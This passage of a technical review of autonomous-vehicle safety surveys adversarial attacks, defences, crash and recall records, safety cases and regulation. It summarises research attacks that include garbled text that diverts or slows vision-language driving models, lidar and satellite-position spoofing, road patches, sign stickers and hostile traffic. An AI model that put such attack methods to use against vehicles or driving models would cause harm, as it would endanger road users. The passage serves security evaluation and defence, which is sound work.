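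In the open-loop test, the attacker could try up to 100 garbled versions of the text for each of 195 scenes. The attack counted as successful if the path's average error grew by more than 1 metre. It succeeded in 33.6 percent of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 11.5 percent with Alpamayo 1.5. In the closed-loop test, the models drove 50 clips in the AlpaSim simulator, and the attacker applied one random corruption at each step without searching for an effective one. The success rates were higher, at 72 percent for Alpamayo 1 and 48 percent for Alpamayo 1.5.

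Accumulation is a likely reason, but the two measures also differ. A closed-loop run counted as a success if, over some stretch of the drive, the car's position was worse than in a clean run by more than a set amount. A long drive has many stretches where this could happen. Requiring the deviation to last longer hardly changed the rates, so brief jumps do not explain them. Simulated runs vary at random, and subtracting a single clean run does not remove this variation. Comparing pairs of clean runs would show how often a run counts as a success without any attack.

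The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 89 percent, refers to changes in the written explanation in the open-loop test. In closed loop, attacks on the explanation succeeded in at most 62 percent of runs. The explanations and the paths were only weakly correlated under attack, and either could change without the other. An engineer therefore cannot rely on the explanation to reveal that the path has gone wrong.

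Most successful attacks did not cause a crash. Attacks on Alpamayo 1 succeeded in 36 of 50 clips (72 percent) but added only about three or four collisions. In corrupted runs, cars that left the road or entered the wrong lane did so 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average than in clean runs.

Well-formed malicious instructions had almost no effect on the models. The text's surface form mattered more than its meaning. Longer text was also easier to exploit. In the open-loop test, the attack success rate for Alpamayo 1's path rose from 15 percent with 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 53 percent with 51 tokens.

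With up to 100 attempts per scene, the attacker used garbled text to at least double the length of Alpamayo 1's explanation in about a quarter of scenes. The time to produce an output grows in proportion to the length of the explanation, so this attack, like the reflection backdoor, uses up the delay margin.

### Attacks that mask an existing failure

Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even when its text was not corrupted. In some of these runs, corrupting the text kept the car on the road by moving it away from the path on which it would have failed. Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not count this as an improvement, because the car was in a situation where small changes decided the outcome.

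Masking makes total failure counts misleading. Suppose ten of 50 clean runs leave the road. If an attack causes five new failures and happens to prevent five of the original ones, the total is still ten, and the attack seems harmless. A paired comparison would show all ten changes, because it reports how many runs changed from success to failure and how many changed from failure to success.

Driving models that use language often have weak baselines. In the main results of BENCH2ADVLM, four such models completed between 3 and 13 percent of routes in closed loop with unaltered inputs. Even a very damaging attack can lower rates this low by only a few points. The completion rate also depends on a second, general-purpose model that Zhang and colleagues use to translate driving advice into steering and pedal commands. One driving model, Dolphins, completed 10 percent of routes with one translator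 and less than 3 percent with another.

### Hostile traffic

An attacker can use another car instead of false data. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested two end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, on more than 500 segments of recorded traffic. Each segment ran twice in the MetaDrive simulator, and an image generator turned the simulated scene into realistic camera pictures. In the first run, the surrounding cars repeated their recorded motion. In the second, one of them followed a new path, chosen from 32 predicted paths because it was plausible, smooth and likely to hit the tested car early.

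| Measure | UniAD, ordinary traffic | UniAD, hostile car | VAD, ordinary traffic | VAD, hostile car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-collision score (1 is best) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Staying on drivable road (1 is best) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Average share of route completed | 91% | 68% | 85% | 65% |
| Segments completed | 87% | 40% | 81% | 41% |

Both networks stayed on the road as well as before, but they could not avoid a car that cut in, braked suddenly or pushed into a junction. A test of lane keeping alone would not have revealed this problem.

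Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the traffic rather than the generated images, and the comparison supports them because both runs used generated images. But UniAD's score for detecting objects was 18.5 on generated images and 37.9 on real ones. A network that detects cars less reliably may still manage easy traffic and fail in hard traffic, so the images may have made the decline steeper. The loop also ran at only two cycles per second, so a car could be cutting in for up to half a second before the network received a new image.

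Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable for any driver. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could help separate these cases, because a collision in which the tested car obeyed every rule would be weak evidence against its network.

### Tests with real sensors, signs and vehicles

Simulators leave out the difficulty of delivering a false signal to a moving sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) overcame this difficulty for lidar, where it had long seemed a protection because the attacker has to hit a small target with a laser. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, they used a system that tracks the sensor automatically to reach a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour from as far as 110 metres away. Their attack removed objects from the lidar's data and succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the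 car had come within braking distance, which they put at 20 metres.

A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 17.4 metres to stop. To stop within those last 20 metres, it would have to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes within 0.16 seconds. The attack also worked against newer lidars that mark their own laser pulses to reject others, a defence that had been a reason to consider the problem largely solved.

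Satellite navigation is easier to falsify, but cars normally combine it with lidar and inertial sensors. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this combination protects the car, using a production-grade fusion program and six sets of recorded sensor data. On every recording, falsified satellite signals moved the estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts, and into the wrong lane of traffic in at least 91 percent. At certain moments the program gave the satellite signal more weight than its other sources, and the false position then dominated the estimate.

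This result is consistent with the theorem that three independent position sources can correct one false source, because the theorem applies to an algorithm that compares the sources and rejects the odd one out. The fusion program instead weighted the sources by their apparent accuracy, which is sensible for random noise but can favour a false source. The high success rates depend on well-chosen attack settings. When the attacker had to find those settings in advance, the average success rate was still above 80 percent.

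*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), by Sato, Shen and colleagues, introduced the road patch that Jiao and colleagues defended against. In 80 scenarios built from real drives, the patch succeeded in more than 97.5 percent of cases and took less than a second on average, which is shorter than a typical driver's reaction time. Sato, Shen and colleagues also tested the consequences on a real car by feeding the recorded effect of the attack into its software, without placing a patch on the road. The car hit the test obstacles in every trial. The experiment confirms that the steering error is dangerous but does not test whether a real patch would produce that error in changing light and weather.

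Researchers have studied altered signs the longest. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A research network misclassified the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The network did not control the car, so this was an open-loop result.

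*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the commercial sign recognition systems of cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to others. The overall success rate was much lower than research on academic networks had suggested.

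Wang and colleagues identify memory as a probable reason. Commercial systems commonly keep a recognised sign in memory for some distance. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore fool the system in every frame in which it might recognise the sign. If an attack had an independent 84.8 percent chance of fooling the network in each of ten frames, it would succeed in all ten only 19 percent of the time. Memory may also help an attacker plant a false sign, since one successful frame could be enough.

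Vision-language models have had much less testing on hardware. Zhang and colleagues connected them to two small robots, Jetbot and LIMO, on a model road layout. Each command ran for half a second before the robot took the next picture and sent it to a server. The experiment shows that these models can control a robot in closed loop outside a simulator. Half a second of fixed steering is tolerable for a slow robot, but a car at 25 metres per second would travel 12.5 metres in that time.

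### Defences and attackers they were not designed for

Testing a defence only against attacks designed for the undefended system favours the defence, because the attacker does not know it exists. Jiao and colleagues tested the 2021 defence for openpilot against patches of varying position and extent, but these were all the same type of attack and targeted the original system. The defence starts when the confidence score drops, so a patch designed to bend the path while keeping the score high might never trigger it. An attacker could also lower the score deliberately to make the car brake.

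Teymoorianfard and colleagues propose a simpler defence against garbled text. A fixed program converts the text to lower case, removes stray characters and replaces misspelt words with the nearest entries in a small vocabulary. This reduced the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's explanation from 84 to 43 percent and added almost no delay. They state that it does not address attackers who adapt to it, changes of meaning or altered images. For a driving system that needs only a few navigation commands, a stricter remedy would be to accept only commands from a fixed list and pass no free text to the network.

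In adversarial training, a second program attacks the controller during training so that the controller learns to drive well despite the attacks. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier attackers were too weak. Many chose the most damaging change at each moment without planning ahead. Others tried to lower the controller's total reward, which includes speed and comfort as well as safety, so they could succeed by making the ride unpleasant.

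Their own attacker is also a learned program, which plans over many steps and earns a reward only for collisions. The controller sets the car's acceleration from its own speed and heading and from the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. The attacker can slightly alter all of these inputs. Two training constraints keep the collision risk low when the data are clean and keep the controller's actions similar with and without the attack.

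Fan and colleagues report a success rate at least 27.9 percent higher than that of earlier methods. Their evaluation is a better test than one against a short-sighted attacker. But a controller trained this way has learned to cope with small changes to a short list of numbers, so the result does not extend to an attacker who makes a lidar miss a car or replaces a measurement entirely. Training also does not prove that the constraints hold for every permitted change, as a guarantee would require, because the training program only tries to meet them on average.

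Fan and colleagues also point out that another kind of learned secure controller, which checks each action for safety before carrying it out, typically assumes clean inputs. When an attack corrupts those inputs, the check approves an action that is safe only for the false state, as with the safety filters discussed earlier.

Trajectory recovery tries to return a car to normal driving after an attack has begun. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for adaptive cruise control. Its trigger uses a model of sensible following behaviour, in which a car accelerates more if the gap is larger or the car ahead is pulling away, and less if its own speed is higher. The system uses the current measurements to calculate how sensitive acceleration is to the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed. If any of these sensitivities falls outside the range found in attack-free driving,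 one network reconstructs the true state from the last eight measurements, and another chooses the next speed.

The test simulated six cars, one with adaptive cruise control, on a 300-metre ring road. Each attack lasted 30 seconds. The six kinds of attack included a frozen speed reading, data about the wrong car and random changes to the acceleration command. The random changes were the most disruptive, making the attacked car's speed vary about 20 times as much as that of the car ahead, compared with half as much in normal driving. With recovery, it varied 0.34 times as much. Across all six attacks, the average error in the gap was between 0.2 and 0.4 metres.

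TRACER's results against unfamiliar attacks are partly favourable. Its networks learned only from attack-free driving with added random noise. Two of the six attacks also consist of random noise, but the other four were new to the system. The simpler prediction networks in the comparison performed much worse on some of these four. One of these networks had an average gap error of more than 10 metres when the attack made the car follow a more distant vehicle.

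The trigger detected all six kinds of attack in every one of ten trials each, usually within 0.1 seconds, but the attacks followed fixed recipes and none tried to avoid the trigger. The frozen speed reading took longer to detect, 8.7 seconds on average, because in steady traffic a frozen speed remains close to the true one and the sensitivities stay within their normal range. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers more than 200 metres in that time. An attacker who chose false values that kept the sensitivities within that range could delay the alarm further or avoid it, as the stealthiness theorems suggest.

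The published detection rate also covers only drives with an attack, so it does not measure how often hard braking in ordinary traffic would trigger the recovery. The simulation does not model the car's engine or brakes. The simulated car reaches the chosen speed at the next time step, a tenth of a second later, while a real car would recover more slowly.

None of these tests includes an attacker who knows how the driving defence works and has redesigned the attack accordingly. The reported reductions therefore show only how well each defence handles the attacks its developers chose.

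### Premises that the experiments break

The table matches each class of experiment with the premise of the proofs that it violates.

| Experiment | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| Altered camera images, road patches and signs | The perception error stays within its stated bound |
| Lidar spoofing that removes an obstacle | The safety filter or monitor receives every relevant obstacle |
| Falsified satellite position | Measurement errors are random, or the estimator can reject a false source |
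| Garbled text that changes the path | The controller depends only on the state and measurements in the model |
| Garbled text that lengthens the explanation | The delay stays below the limit used in the proof |
| Hostile traffic | Other road users stay within the assumed limits on their behaviour |
| False gap or speed in adaptive cruise control | The controller receives the true state, or one within the error bound |
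| False acceleration command | The vehicle carries out the command that the controller computed |

Hostile traffic differs from the other attacks because it can violate the guarantee's premise even when every measurement is correct, so better or additional sensors would not restore it. The engineer has to assume worse behaviour from other drivers, which means larger gaps and slower driving.

An attack can be invisible to a passenger and still lie outside the set of image changes that a proof covers, because visibility and coverage are measured differently. Zeng and colleagues call their attack imperceptible because the altered images score well on measures of visual similarity. Certificates from randomized smoothing instead cover changes up to a certified radius. If every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes by 1 percent of the full brightness range, a person would hardly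 notice, but the change measures 3.9 on the scale used for that radius. The largest radius that Yang, Kim and colleagues certified for their road images is 2.26.

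## What crash, recall and incident records show

When a vehicle in ordinary service crashes or makes a strange manoeuvre, the company or regulator has to work out why, unlike the researchers in the experiments, who caused the failures themselves. The most detailed public records come from the United States, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports on automated vehicles and publishes recall filings.

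### Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between July 2021 and December 2024, and compares them with 222 billion miles driven by everyone else in those urban areas. The human figures exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

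Companies had to report even scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They found 64 reportable driverless crashes, including doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's count.

| Crashes | Waymo, number | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
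|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate. By city, it was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, which is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, but this hardly affects the overall comparison. At each city's human rate, Waymo's miles would have produced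 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

Road type is a more serious problem. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, but nobody has published the mileage needed to check this. The injury figures also favour Waymo because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. The institute is independent, but the crash descriptions and mileage come from Waymo. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so the result applies only to Waymo.

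Waymo vehicles were involved in no fatal crashes during the study period. At the human rate, only about 1.1 would be expected over the same distance, so average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same record.

Waymo (2026) has since analysed more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, in those four cities and Atlanta. Its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer with any reported injury. Waymo's safety page also gives the first figure as 47 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had three and human drivers would have had about 50. Because there were so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone ranges from a reduction of about 82 percent to one of about 99 percent. Waymo has a commercial interest in the result, but the insurers' study reached a similar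 conclusion for an earlier period.

Single-vehicle crashes are probably the best place to look for failures of the steering loop. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said that the Waymo cars "have never run off the road into trees". They had four single-vehicle crashes, compared with the 27 expected at the human rate. This is good evidence that the loops track their paths well in ordinary conditions. It does not show how much delay or distortion they could tolerate, because a loop with a thin stability margin can steer normally until something uses up that margin.

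Waymo's cars were hit from behind no more often than human-driven cars, and perhaps less often. This is relevant to the earlier concern that a cautious safety filter could brake unnecessarily and endanger the car behind. But these drives involved no known attack, and an attacker could time false braking for when another car was following closely.

### The faults behind recalls and investigations

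Only one of the main faults that US regulators recorded in 2025 and 2026 may have been a failure of tracking control. The others were in perception or planning, which a stability margin does not affect.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, gives Waymo's account of an incident on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Perception had worked, and the account contains no sign that the car strayed from its planned path, so the fault lay in planning. The steering loop's stability margin could matter only once the car was in the water, where the tyres produce less force and the loop's gain falls. The earlier loop with a disk margin of 0.46 tolerates a fall to 63 percent of the normal gain, but a car that has begun to float can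 hardly steer.

A safety filter would have stopped the car only if an engineer had excluded deep water from the safe set. Waymo's first remedy applied a similar exclusion to the whole fleet, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first cause is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. The problem continued after the July filing. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over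 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then issued another recall, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes, before it had a remedy. The insurers' study excludes freeways, so its crash rates do not cover the conditions behind these two recalls.

Another Waymo recall, announced the same day, followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals and puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488. The car most likely dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, which would be a fault in how perception or planning retains information about past events.

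The Zoox case is mainly about perception. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote employee guided it as it reversed out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The hard braking suggests that the car responded once it recognised the hazard, but too late to stay out. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event, and updated all 105 vehicles in July. A perception error bound calibrated in clear air would not have covered such smoke.

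Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, relies only on cameras and needs a human driver to watch the road. A separate degradation detection system is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA upgraded its investigation in March 2026 after nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the warning came immediately before impact or not at all. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

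A car will not brake for a vehicle that is missing from its estimate of the road, whatever the stability margin of its controller. The driver also needs an early warning, because at 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before starting to brake.

Radar once gave Tesla's cars a second sensor for checking whether a perception error bound still held. Tesla dropped radar from mid-2021, so the degradation detector has to detect poor camera visibility from the cameras' own images. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long the software takes to detect that the camera view has deteriorated. The answers would be close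 to the numbers an engineer needs to state a perception error bound.

The defect remains an allegation. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA (2026) opened the new phase of the investigation, it estimated that 3.2 million vehicles had the software.

The fault closest to lane keeping is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which covers Zoox vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. The planned path may have crossed the line, or the car may have failed to follow a path that did not. The description of the defect fits both explanations, and a stability margin could have helped only in the second case. Another Zoox recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), concerns tracking in the perception sense. The software could lose track of a pedestrian or other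 vulnerable person right beside the car.

A software update does not always remove a fault. In late 2025, Waymo updated its whole fleet because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency has not yet established the cause.

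### Faults that a whole fleet shares

In the flood recall, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the 3,791 vehicles had the defect. They all ran the same driving system, so any of them might have driven into floodwater. A proof about one vehicle does not model the connection that a shared driving system creates between vehicles.

Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in the road on a given day. On average, one car stops per day. If the stops are independent, ten or more cars stop on the same day less than once in 20,000 years. If they all have a single cause, such as the failure of a server that every car depends on, all 1,000 stop together about once every three years. Each car is equally reliable in both cases, so a guarantee about one car doesn't show how often many cars will stop together.

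The stoppage of a robotaxi fleet in Wuhan, China, is evidence about the systems the cars share more than about how they steer. A car that halts when it loses contact or detects an internal fault may be doing what its safety proof requires. But the proof counts the stopped car as safe and does not cover an ambulance stuck behind it or the other cars that stopped for the same reason. To cover them, an engineer would have to add the servers, maps, radio links and software updates to the model and define a safe set for the whole fleet, for example by limiting how many cars may stop on one stretch of road.

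Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo restricted where all its affected cars could drive the same day as the flood incident. An intruder who gained control of that update process could reach as many cars equally quickly.

### Malicious interference with vehicles in service

These crash, recall and investigation records contain no event attributed to someone manipulating the driving software. Two other forms of interference are easy to confuse with such an attack.

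In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million conventional cars, which had no automated driving system, after researchers demonstrated that they could control a Jeep over a network. Robotaxis have remote channels by design, like the one Zoox used to guide its car away from the fire. The federal crash data do not distinguish between an employee who operates a vehicle remotely and one who only advises it, so an intruder using the same channel would probably not show up in them.

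Bystanders can obstruct a robotaxi without any technical access. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised some by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars' sensors and software were intact, and the cars stopped as a precaution against an unexpected object. Such interference takes cars out of service and can block a road, but it does not show that anyone can steer them.

### Why few recorded attacks would not show resistance

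If a random fault had never occurred in 220 million miles, an engineer could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it occurs less than once in about 73 million miles. This calculation does not work for attacks, because an attacker may wait for a valuable target or a newly discovered weakness. A period without attacks is therefore weak evidence about the next day. Measuring resistance to attacks also requires knowing how many were attempted, which crash statistics do not record.

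The statistics are evidence against a large attack campaign that has already caused many crashes, because it would have raised the crash rate. A small campaign could go unnoticed, since chance variation around Waymo's 64 crashes ranges from roughly 49 to 82, and ten crashes caused by attacks would not stand out.

Many successful attacks would never appear in crash data, because companies report collisions, not every lane deviation. A false position that puts a car 5 centimetres over the line usually harms nobody. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without a reported collision or injury, and those events became known through sources other than crash data.

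An attack can look like an ordinary error even after a crash. If a laser removed a vehicle from a lidar's data, the car's log would contain no vehicle, just as it would if the network had failed to recognise one. Investigators may have little other evidence. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description and all of some. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

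If an unaltered camera recording clearly shows a vehicle that is missing from the lidar data, the lidar data were wrong. Investigators would still need the raw laser returns to decide whether someone had falsified the data.

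## How proofs and test results enter a safety case

A proof covers a model, a test covers the conditions that someone tried, and a crash record covers past driving. Developers and regulators deciding whether a car may drive on public roads need to combine all three, and they increasingly do so in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

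A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement such as "the car stays in its lane". Evidence is a proof, a test report or a record, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

### An argument for lane keeping

The earlier motorway example had 0.85 metres of clearance on each side of the car and a steering loop with quickness q = 1 per second. Suppose the claim is that this car stays in its lane at 25 metres per second on a straight road, even if a disturbance turns it 0.05 radians off course. Three smaller claims support it:

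- The tracking loop is stable and, with correct measurements, lets the car drift at most 0.46 metres after the disturbance.
- The position error never exceeds 0.30 metres.
- The sensor data are authentic, so nobody has falsified the measurements or the signals on which they depend.

The argument connects these claims by adding the drift from the disturbance to the drift from position errors, which is valid because the loop is linear. A brief position error of unit area at time zero moves the car by qe^(−qt)(2 − qt) at time t, and the area under the absolute value of this curve is 1.27. An error that never exceeds ε therefore moves the car by at most 1.27ε, however it varies over time. The total is 0.46 + 1.27 × 0.30 = 0.84 metres, which leaves 1 centimetre of clearance. These figures assume no delay, so a real safety case would recalculate them with the car's measured delay.

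The claim about position error relies on the data being authentic, because an error bound estimated from attack-free drives does not cover an attack. The 0.9-metre falsification described earlier would put the car over the line while all the evidence for stability remained valid. Even authentic data are not sufficient, because a patch on the road can mislead the perception network.

The weakest evidence also limits the conclusion. If the error bound comes from conformal prediction and holds on 99 percent of drives, the safety case supports lane keeping on only 99 percent of drives, however rigorous the stability proof is.

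### Evidence and runtime checks

Each claim needs evidence before the car drives and a check that can reveal, during the drive, that the claim has become false.

| Claim | Evidence before driving | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| The loop is stable and drifts little | Stability certificate with a disk margin; drift calculation; track tests of delay and steering response | Measure the total delay, and compare the car's turning with the turning its model predicts |
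| The position error stays within 0.30 metres | Errors on whole recorded drives, measured against an accurate reference | Compare independent position sources; detect unusual images |
| The sensor data are authentic | Security review, attempted intrusions, and spoofing tests on the actual sensors | Verify signatures and time stamps; look for physical traces of spoofing |

Junnarkar and colleagues intend their certified networks to replace conventional controllers in applications that require a margin. An engineer can also use their stability condition to search for the largest margin it certifies, then report that number in the safety case instead of only reporting that the controller passed. But the certificate applies to one set of network weights and one vehicle model, so a retrained network needs a new certificate, as does the same network in a heavier car.

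Even when position sources are compared, an attacker who falsifies one can hide an error of up to three times each source's accuracy, as in the earlier comparison of camera and radar. Each source must therefore be accurate to 0.10 metres to keep the undetected error within 0.30 metres.

A digital signature does not prove that an image is new. Curran and colleagues describe an attack on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in which replaying stored scene data was enough to cause serious accidents. A time stamp or counter inside the signed message helps against replay but not against a laser aimed at a lidar, because the lidar signs whatever it measures. Some defences look for the "shadow" that remains in lidar data after an attacker has removed an object, but the attacker may be able to cover the shadow with another false signal.

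### Which standard covers which failure

Several standards divide these failures by cause.

| Document | Edition or date | Subject | Place in the lane-keeping argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | A sensor or steering computer breaks |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Hazards without a fault, from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse | Glare or faded paint makes the position error too large |
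| ISO/SAE 21434 | First edition, 2021 | Cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's life | Someone falsifies data or changes software |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since 2021 | Legal approval of a manufacturer's cybersecurity management and its vehicles | The same attacks, as a condition of sale |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Training data leave the network with dangerous errors |
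| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Content and assessment of safety cases for autonomous products | The argument omits a hazard or relies on weak evidence |

A deliberate attack on the scene fits this division badly. Suppose a dark patch on the road bends the planned path. If a road repair left the patch by accident, the hazard belongs to ISO 21448, and engineers ask how often such patches occur. If someone laid it on purpose, it is a cybersecurity matter, and engineers ask how difficult the attack is. The network makes the same error in both cases, so a safety case needs one claim about the network's response to such patches, with both analyses attached.

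### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two almost identical texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU and Japan and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to adopt.

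Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object. This seems unlikely, since The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the members voted and all of them agreed. The secretary of the UN working party expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

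The UN texts make the safety case central to approval. According to Inside Global Tech, manufacturers must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, and report serious events after the car goes on sale. Authorities review the safety case and audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

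Much of the detail remained unsettled in late 2026. The website GlobalAutoRegs collects records of the UN negotiations in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and also lists proposals made since the vote. In September, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no matching provisions for assessing some of its requirements. In October, Japan proposed discussing end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and whether they need their own requirements. The group responsible for amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

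A Dutch proposal would add a management system for AI, covering data, training, testing and changes to the model. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates. This is practical for companies that retrain often, but if an update changes the weights of a certified controller, somebody has to repeat the stability proof even if no new approval is required.

The European Commission is studying indicators that could reveal danger before a crash. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such indicators could be used in the monitoring that Regulation 185 requires. But if a car calculates this distance from its own sensors, an attacker who falsifies the distance also falsifies the indicator.

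### United States rules

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Later federal activity was mainly guidance and proposals. The draft global regulation in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. Under the agreement, after the favourable vote, the United States is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

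NHTSA last issued guidance on automated driving in 2017, and it announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it would replace this guidance chapter by chapter. It opened the consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. NHTSA presented the UN working group with a list of possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. The guidance will be voluntary.

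Most of the binding changes NHTSA is preparing concern the vehicle rather than the driving software. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) counts eight planned rules to modernise ten vehicle safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains one proposal, which would adapt the brake standard to cars without pedals. NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

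Stricter rules are under discussion. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems in a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Congress was considering a federal framework, but the open questions include the safety standards and how far federal law should override state rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

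### Stability margins in road and aviation rules

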